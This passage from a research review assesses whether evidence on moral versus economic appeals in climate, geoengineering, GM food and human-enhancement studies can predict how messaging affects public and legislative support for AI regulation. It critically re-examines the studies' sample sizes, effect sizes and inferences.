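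Conservatives do not all agree, however. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counted 276 AI-related state laws from 2023 to 2025, of which only 33, in 12 states, had rules specifically for AI developers or deployers. The institute argues that the laws express shared American concerns such as humanity, safety, transparency and accountability. Most of these concerns fit the values of care or security better than wealth or status.

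The count is useful evidence against the claim that companies face different rules in every state, but it is much weaker evidence about values. Laws contain what legislators could agree to pass, which may differ from what the public wants or what the sponsors first proposed. The institute also supports state regulation, so it has a reason to emphasise agreement.

Legislators may pass a law without being persuaded by the arguments made for it. Sponsors often choose their words after they know who will vote for the bill, and they may talk about children because everyone already agrees on protecting them. Other bills need hardly any argument. Illinois's 2019 law on job interviews, for example, got through its House committee with no debate and no witnesses.

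Researchers could measure persuasion more directly with field experiments like those in *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018), which studied how staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussion affect the positions legislators take on policy. They could randomly give each legislator a fairness briefing, an economic briefing or a plain description of the same AI bill, with equally strong facts in the two briefings, and then record who sponsored the bill and how each member voted.

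Sample size would be the main difficulty. In a chamber of 100 members, an experiment comparing two briefings could reliably detect only effects of about 0.57 standard deviations or more, far larger than a briefing is likely to have. Legislators also talk to one another, so members who received different briefings would soon hear both arguments. Researchers would probably have to study similar bills in many states at once and randomly assign whole legislatures rather than individual members.

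## Do findings from climate, genetic engineering and other technologies carry over to AI?

Much of the evidence that moral appeals work better than economic ones comes from environmental campaigns. Most of it concerns personal behavior, such as recycling, and it is weaker than commonly believed. Experiments on support for climate laws have found much smaller effects. A few of the findings are worth testing on AI, but none shows how a message would change support for AI rules.

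### Money or the environment?

Keeping a car's tyres at the right pressure saves fuel, so a campaigner can recommend it as a way to save money or cut emissions. Bolderdijk, Steg and colleagues (2013) tested both appeals in three studies, reported in *Comparing the effectiveness of monetary versus moral motives in environmental campaigning*.

In Study 1, 98 Dutch drivers imagined seeing one of two signs at a petrol station. Those who read the environmental sign expected to feel slightly better about following it (5.66 out of 7, compared with 5.15 for the money sign), although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). But the drivers also rated a 1.5% saving on fuel as slightly more worthwhile than a 1.5% cut in emissions. They cared about the money but seem not to have liked the idea of acting for it. Bolderdijk and colleagues attribute this to people preferring to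 see themselves as "green" rather than "greedy".

In Study 2, 51 psychology students compared the two signs and said the environmental one would make them feel better. The preference was stronger among students who had just circled words such as "I" and "me" in a story, which fits the idea that self-image matters. The paper reports a very large effect size for the overall preference (1.49), but dividing the mean's distance from the neutral point by the standard deviation gives half that (0.74).

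People usually cite Study 3. The researchers put up signs at a petrol station in Virginia that offered coupons for a free tyre check, and counted how many coupons customers took over 22 days.

| Reason on the sign | Coupons taken | Estimated share of those who looked at the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 11 | 8.7% |
| None | 7 | 5.5% |
| Safety | 5 | 4.0% |
| Money | 0 | 0% |

Customers took only 23 coupons in the whole experiment. If they were equally likely to take a coupon from the money sign and the plain one, and each decided independently, all seven coupons taken from those two signs would come from the same sign only 1.6% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that the money sign put people off. But a split at least as uneven as the 11 to 7 between the environmental and plain signs would happen by chance about half the time, so the experiment doesn't show that the environmental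 sign worked better than giving no reason. The money sign also had a picture of burning dollar bills, which may have put off some customers whatever they thought of saving money.

The savings were also small, since 1.5% of a $2,000 annual fuel bill is $30. Bolderdijk and colleagues say that economic appeals may work better when the savings are large and people don't already know about them, as with home insulation. But the problem may not be limited to tyres. In another study, emphasising the money people could save made them less willing to enrol in an energy-saving programme.

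### Does the reason for one good deed affect the next?

The other well-known result is about spillover. Evans, Maio and colleagues (2013) gave students either environmental or financial reasons to share car journeys, then observed whether they used a recycling bin or a general one. In the first experiment, 89% of the students who had read the environmental reasons recycled, compared with 45% of the control group, according to *Another study finds "green" behavior complicated* (2012). Financial reasons made no significant difference, and nor did a combination of both reasons in the second experiment. According to a Cardiff University announcement, spillover may occur only when people see the environmental reasons alone.

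The second experiment had 50 students in at least three groups, so the groups averaged no more than 17 people. By the usual sample-size rule, it could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation, or nearly 50 percentage points. The combined message could have increased recycling a lot without the researchers detecting it. The first experiment's 44-point gap is also far larger than a few lines of text usually produce, so the true effect is probably smaller.

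Students who read the financial reasons recycled about as much as the control group. If appeals to money suppressed concern for others, as Tom Crompton argued in *Common Cause*, these students should have recycled less. This research therefore doesn't support his argument, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

No large, close replication of either experiment seems to exist. In a related German experiment, Steinhorst and colleagues (2015) gave people tips for saving electricity and described the savings in either money or carbon emissions. Both versions made people more willing to save electricity. The carbon version also made them more willing to do other things for the climate, while the money version made them neither more nor less willing. Evans found the same pattern, although Steinhorst measured intentions.

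Spillover looks weaker when researchers measure what people do over a longer period. Encouraging people to buy sustainable products for six weeks had no significant effect on their other green behaviour. A 2019 meta-analysis by Alexander Maki and colleagues found that adopting one green behaviour slightly increased people's intentions to adopt others, but not their behaviour or support for environmental policies.

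Messages can also fail to change even the behaviour they are about. *(Ineffective) Messages to Encourage Recycling* (2013) describes a trial in Peru of nine messages, some about environmental benefits and some about social ones. None had a significant effect on recycling, but giving households a bin did. Inconvenience probably kept these people from recycling, and appeals to values cannot make recycling more convenient.

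### Support for climate policy

Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath (2016) ran two survey experiments, with about 1,700 people in total, on support for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. They replaced the usual justification, reducing the risks of climate change, with one of three others: innovation and green jobs, stronger communities, or better health. None of the three clearly increased support. They concluded that simple reframing is unlikely to help and that campaigners might as well keep talking about climate risk.

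Their result is a better guide to support for AI rules than the petrol station study, because they measured support for a policy and one of their messages was economic. It is evidence against a large advantage for either kind of appeal, but a small one is still possible, because a sample of 1,700 divided among several messages can't reliably detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

Larger collections of evidence suggest that effects of about that size are typical. Jacob Rode and colleagues (2021) pooled 76 American experiments that tried to change attitudes to climate change and found an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations. Attitudes to policy were harder to change than belief in climate change itself. A study would need about 2,500 people per group to detect an effect that small, and almost none of the experiments on AI messages had that many.

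*How to Best Motivate Personal Climate Action* (Neigenfind, 2024) describes the biggest single test, in which nearly 250 researchers surveyed around 60,000 people in 63 countries to compare ways of encouraging climate action. Having people write a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, but by only 2.6%. Messages meant to provoke negative emotions raised willingness to share information by 12%. None of the eleven approaches increased the most effortful behaviour, a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several reduced it.

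The letter is close to an appeal to benevolence, so its success fits the idea that care for others builds support for policy. But writing a letter takes more thought than reading a campaign message, so a message would probably have less effect. The choice of outcome also matters, since the approach that worked best for one outcome in the tournament did not work best for another.

### Do people's values predict how they respond?

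*Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* (2025) reports two experiments with Texans. In the first, 472 people read about extreme weather. Some also read about a hurricane that had hit Texas, and others about a cyclone in Africa. The researchers expected the Texan example to make climate change feel closer, but it didn't, and neither example affected support for climate policy. Self-transcendence values predicted concern about climate change, support for policy and willingness to act, while self-enhancement values did not.

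The two results are not comparable, so they do not show that values matter more than messages. One concerns lifelong differences in people's values, and the other the effect of a one-paragraph message. With about 157 people per group, the experiment could also have missed any effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations.

In the second experiment, 414 people could do unpaid work, checking rows of numbers, to earn donations for an environmental group. People with stronger self-transcendence values, such as caring about others, did more of this work, but the correlation (a partial correlation of roughly 0.11) was about half as strong as the one between these values and policy support (roughly 0.21). This is one reason not to assume that results about behaviour also apply to policy support, or the reverse.

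Writing about a time when climate change had made them anxious raised people's anxiety more than reading about a recent Texas wildfire did. The paper suggests that this kind of writing could increase engagement more than information about local impacts. However, the researchers randomly assigned the writing task but not the anxiety, and people who already cared about the climate would naturally feel more anxious and support more policies.

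*Effects of matching climate change appeals to personal values* (Birkenbach and Egloff, 2024) looked more directly at which appeals suit which people. In the main study, 404 people rated four posters. Two said protecting the planet was good for everyone or for nature. The other two said it protected your own well-being or let you keep doing what you enjoy. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the ratings were when people held a value one standard deviation more strongly.

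| Value | Posters about others and nature | Posters about yourself |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +0.40 | +0.19 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.09 (not significant) | +0.20 |

People with strong self-transcendence values liked all the posters more than other people did, while people with strong self-enhancement values liked only the posters that appealed to self-interest more. If AI messages work the same way, a campaign could add an appeal to self-interest without losing many of the people who care most about others.

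But the participants only said how persuasive and likeable the posters were. Nobody measured whether the posters changed opinions, so Birkenbach and Egloff go too far when they say that self-interested people "can likely be convinced" to support climate action. They do cite a study by Nilsson and others in which people with strong self-enhancement values were more favourable to environmental policies when the explanation highlighted personal benefits. Neither poster mentioned money, so the results provide little evidence about economic appeals concerning AI.

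Combining appeals in one message may make it less persuasive. In *Individual differences in values determine the relative persuasiveness* (2017), a study of 210 people, appeals that matched a reader's values were more persuasive than appeals that gave both environmental and financial reasons. Campaigners who can't choose their audience may still prefer the combined version, because an appeal that matches one reader's values won't match another's.

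### Geoengineering: a convincing argument that changed nobody's mind

Geoengineering is large-scale intervention in the climate to counteract global warming, such as reflecting sunlight back into space. As with advanced AI, experts disagree about whether it is too dangerous to develop. Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, showed 610 British people a factsheet ending with a quotation from an invented scientist. In one version, the scientist warned that some countries would unfairly use geoengineering as an excuse not to cut their own emissions. In another, he praised it for making green taxes unnecessary and sparing businesses from regulation. A control group read a neutral statement.

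The first argument is partly about fairness, and the second is partly about prosperity and freedom. People found the fairness argument more convincing, but neither argument had a significant effect on views of geoengineering. Both estimates were below 0.1 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.2.

A pollster who asked only which argument was more convincing would have ranked the fairness argument first. But people can find an argument convincing without thinking it important enough to change their overall view. The same caution applies to the Seismic Foundation's ranking of AI messages.

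Corner and Pidgeon also measured both kinds of value. People with stronger self-enhancement values were more favourable to geoengineering, while self-transcendence values made no difference.

### Genetically modified food and nanotubes

James Druckman and Toby Bolsen (2011) studied opinions on genetically modified (GM) food and carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes of carbon with possible uses in energy. Most people knew little about nanotubes, so the researchers could observe them forming an opinion. Adding scientific facts to an argument made it hardly more persuasive. Once people had formed an opinion, they interpreted new facts in its favour.

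These results suggest that small factual differences between AI messages may not distort an experiment's comparison of the values they appeal to much. They also suggest that the first argument people hear about an unfamiliar technology could have a lasting influence, because it affects how they interpret what they hear later. However, the later message usually had more influence in Chong and Druckman's experiments.

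Spendrup, Eriksson and Fernqvist (2021), in *Swedish consumers´ attitudes and values to genetic modification and conventional plant breeding*, surveyed 1,500 Swedes about genetically modified fruit and vegetables. People who gave more priority to universalism and benevolence were more negative about genetic modification, and those who gave more priority to power and achievement were more positive. The strongest of these correlations was 0.17, so no single value explained more than 3% of the differences in opinion. A survey like this can't show that values affect attitudes, although Spendrup and colleagues write that the values "influenced" them.

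The survey didn't ask about regulation. Someone who dislikes GM vegetables may want a ban or a label, or may just not buy them.

Together with the German survey on AI by Kero and colleagues, these studies show how values relate to opinions in four areas:

| What people judged | People who value power and achievement | People who value the welfare of others |
|---|---|---|
| AI (Germany) | More favourable | No clear link |
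| GM fruit and vegetables (Sweden) | More favourable | Less favourable |
| Geoengineering (Britain) | More favourable | No clear link |
| Climate policy (Texas) | No clear link | More favourable |

People who value success seem to like any new technology. The last row is different, perhaps because it is about a protective policy rather than a technology. AI oversight is also a protective policy, so self-transcendence values may predict support for it even though they don't predict attitudes to AI. But this is only a guess, because the surveys used different questions in different countries.

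### Wanting a technology and wanting it regulated

The most informative comparison is with technologies that would alter the human body or mind. *Human Enhancement Technologies* (Immordino, Macis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,556 Americans in October 2025. Each person read about one hypothetical treatment, either an implant or a genetic change. The researchers randomly varied whether it would improve skin, resistance to infection, or memory and concentration (labelled "productivity"). They also varied whether it would restore normal abilities or exceed them, and how severe its rare side effects would be.

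Respondents said whether they would use the treatment, how strictly the government should regulate it, and how ethically concerned they were. The table shows the effect of each feature. Health and productivity are compared with improving the skin, and a heritable genetic change is compared with an implant.

| Feature | Would use it (percentage points) | Desired regulation (standard deviations) | Ethical concern (standard deviations) |
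|---|---|---|---|
| Health | +10.4 | +0.06 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Productivity | +5.2 | −0.42 | +0.19 |
| Severe side effects | −5.2 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Goes beyond normal abilities | −5.5 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Heritable genetic change | +3.2 | +0.06 | +0.12 |

Productivity treatments caused more ethical concern than skin treatments, but people wanted them regulated much less. A campaigner who measured only concern would have wrongly expected people to want productivity treatments regulated more.

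Immordino and colleagues think that respondents were worried about who would get the treatments, not about safety. They said it would be unfair if only those who could afford the treatment benefited, and they were more willing to subsidise productivity treatments than skin treatments. If so, a fairness message can build support for making a technology cheaper rather than for testing it. "Only rich families can afford the best AI tutors" and "hiring software rejects good applicants because of their race" are both about fairness, but only the second is a reason for an audit.

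One part of the experiment came close to testing a fairness message. One group read that a productivity implant would mainly help people with college-level skills, another read that it would mainly help people with high-school-level skills, and a third read nothing about who would benefit. All three groups wanted almost the same level of regulation, between 1.08 and 1.16 points lower than for skin treatments on a ten-point scale. Telling people that the benefits would be unequal did not make them want stricter rules, though the groups were too small to rule out an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

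The productivity descriptions promised better study results and careers, so they also appealed to achievement. The comparison doesn't show whether appeals to achievement reduce demand for regulation, because the product changed along with the appeal. People may think that a memory implant needs different rules from a skin treatment. To test the appeal, a study would have to describe the same implant in both ways.

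Many people were also willing to use treatments that they wanted regulated. About 53% would have used the one they read about, while 44% of all respondents wanted strict regulation, 32% wanted moderate regulation and only 6% wanted a ban. Only about half the sample wanted strict regulation or a ban, and willing users were less likely than others to want either, so the abstract probably overstates the result when it says that most willing users favour strict regulation. Similarly, most daily AI users want the government to do more to regulate AI.

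### How AI differs

Researchers in the environmental experiments asked people to change what they do, whereas campaigners for AI oversight ask them to support a rule that mostly binds companies. Taking a tyre coupon to save $30 may make someone feel greedy, but supporting AI testing because it protects American jobs can feel public-spirited, even to someone who hopes to benefit. Appeals to money should therefore be less likely to backfire for AI rules than they were at the petrol station. Inconvenience should also matter less, because saying you support a law takes little effort. Opinions on AI rules may still be hard to change, since attitudes to policy were harder to shift than beliefs in the climate experiments.

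AI also differs from climate change in who bears the harm. Many people in rich countries think climate change will mainly hurt others, such as future generations, so an appeal to care for others fits the problem. AI could eliminate their own jobs or harm their own children, so appeals to personal security have a stronger basis for AI than for climate. Concern about wages can also be an argument for regulating AI, whereas it is often an argument against climate rules. But most Americans already see a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs, so another warning may add little.

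Few people have knowingly used geoengineering or a genetic enhancement, but many use AI every day and can check claims about it against their own experience, as Engagious' participants did with the claim that AI makes people dumber. Exaggerated promises about AI should fail to persuade them for the same reason. Daily use may also make people think about what they would lose under a strict rule, such as a ban on a chatbot they rely on, though so far everyday users want regulation almost as much as everyone else.

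Climate change divides American parties far more than AI regulation does. In the 63-country test, the messages worked mainly on people who were not already sceptical about climate change. AI regulation has fewer committed sceptics, even among Republicans, so a good message has a better chance of persuading people in both parties, though there are also fewer people left to persuade. If AI rules become as partisan as climate policy, the climate results will become a better guide to how messages about AI work. State legislators' disputes over racial bias suggest how that could happen.

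AI is also more familiar than the technologies in these experiments. Only 28% of Corner and Pidgeon's participants had heard of geoengineering, and over a third of Immordino's had never heard of human enhancement technologies. Druckman and Bolsen's results suggest that people with settled opinions resist new information, so a message about AI should have less effect now than it would have had in 2021. Particular harms can still be new to people. For example, most of Engagious' participants had not heard about the Hugging Face break-in. Familiarity can also reduce concern. Spendrup and colleagues report that the share of Europeans concerned about GM ingredients fell from over 60% in 2006 to 27% in 2019, though the surveys may have asked about it differently. If people use AI for years without serious trouble, support for oversight could fall too, whatever campaigners say.

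Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, and most scientists regard approved GM food as safe, but AI experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. An opponent of AI rules can easily find a respected scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated, so appeals that rely on expert warnings should be weaker for AI than for climate. Appeals based on documented cases, such as a wrongful arrest, are less vulnerable to expert disagreement. Even when experts agree, they don't always persuade the public, and many people distrusted GM food despite the scientific consensus.

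### Which findings are worth testing on AI?

The result most likely to apply to AI is that concern about a technology, or a convincing argument against it, doesn't reliably lead people to want stricter rules. Researchers found this for both geoengineering and human enhancement. Brodeur and colleagues' texts about AI and the environment also changed beliefs much more than support for regulation.

Evans's spillover result is a reasonable hypothesis for AI, and its prediction differs from that of Crompton's argument. Suppose people read an economic case for AI testing and then say whether AI companies should have to compensate those they harm. If Evans is right, they should support compensation as much as a control group does, while people who read a fairness case for testing should support it more. If Crompton is right, the economic case should reduce support below the control group's. The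 climate evidence favours Evans, but only weakly, because most of it measures small pro-environmental actions rather than support for laws.

Another idea worth testing is that people with self-transcendence values respond to almost any argument for a protective policy, while people with self-enhancement values need an argument that appeals to their own interests. If this is true, economic arguments for AI rules would reach people whom fairness arguments miss. So far the evidence comes mostly from ratings of climate posters.

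The claim that appeals to money backfire doesn't carry over to AI rules, because the evidence from the petrol station and the energy-saving programme is about people's own behaviour, not their support for laws. The effect sizes in Evans's experiments don't carry over either, and campaigners should expect effects closer to the 0.08 standard deviations that Rode and colleagues found. We also can't infer who will support AI oversight from who likes GM food or geoengineering, because surveys on those topics measured attitudes to the technologies themselves.

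Whether Bernauer and McGrath's null result carries over to AI is harder to judge. Most Americans had heard the case for climate policy many times and could follow their party's position, so a new justification could have little effect. Fewer people have heard the case for testing AI systems before release, so a new argument for it could have more effect. But support for AI rules is already high, which leaves less room to increase it, and nobody has measured which of these factors matters more.
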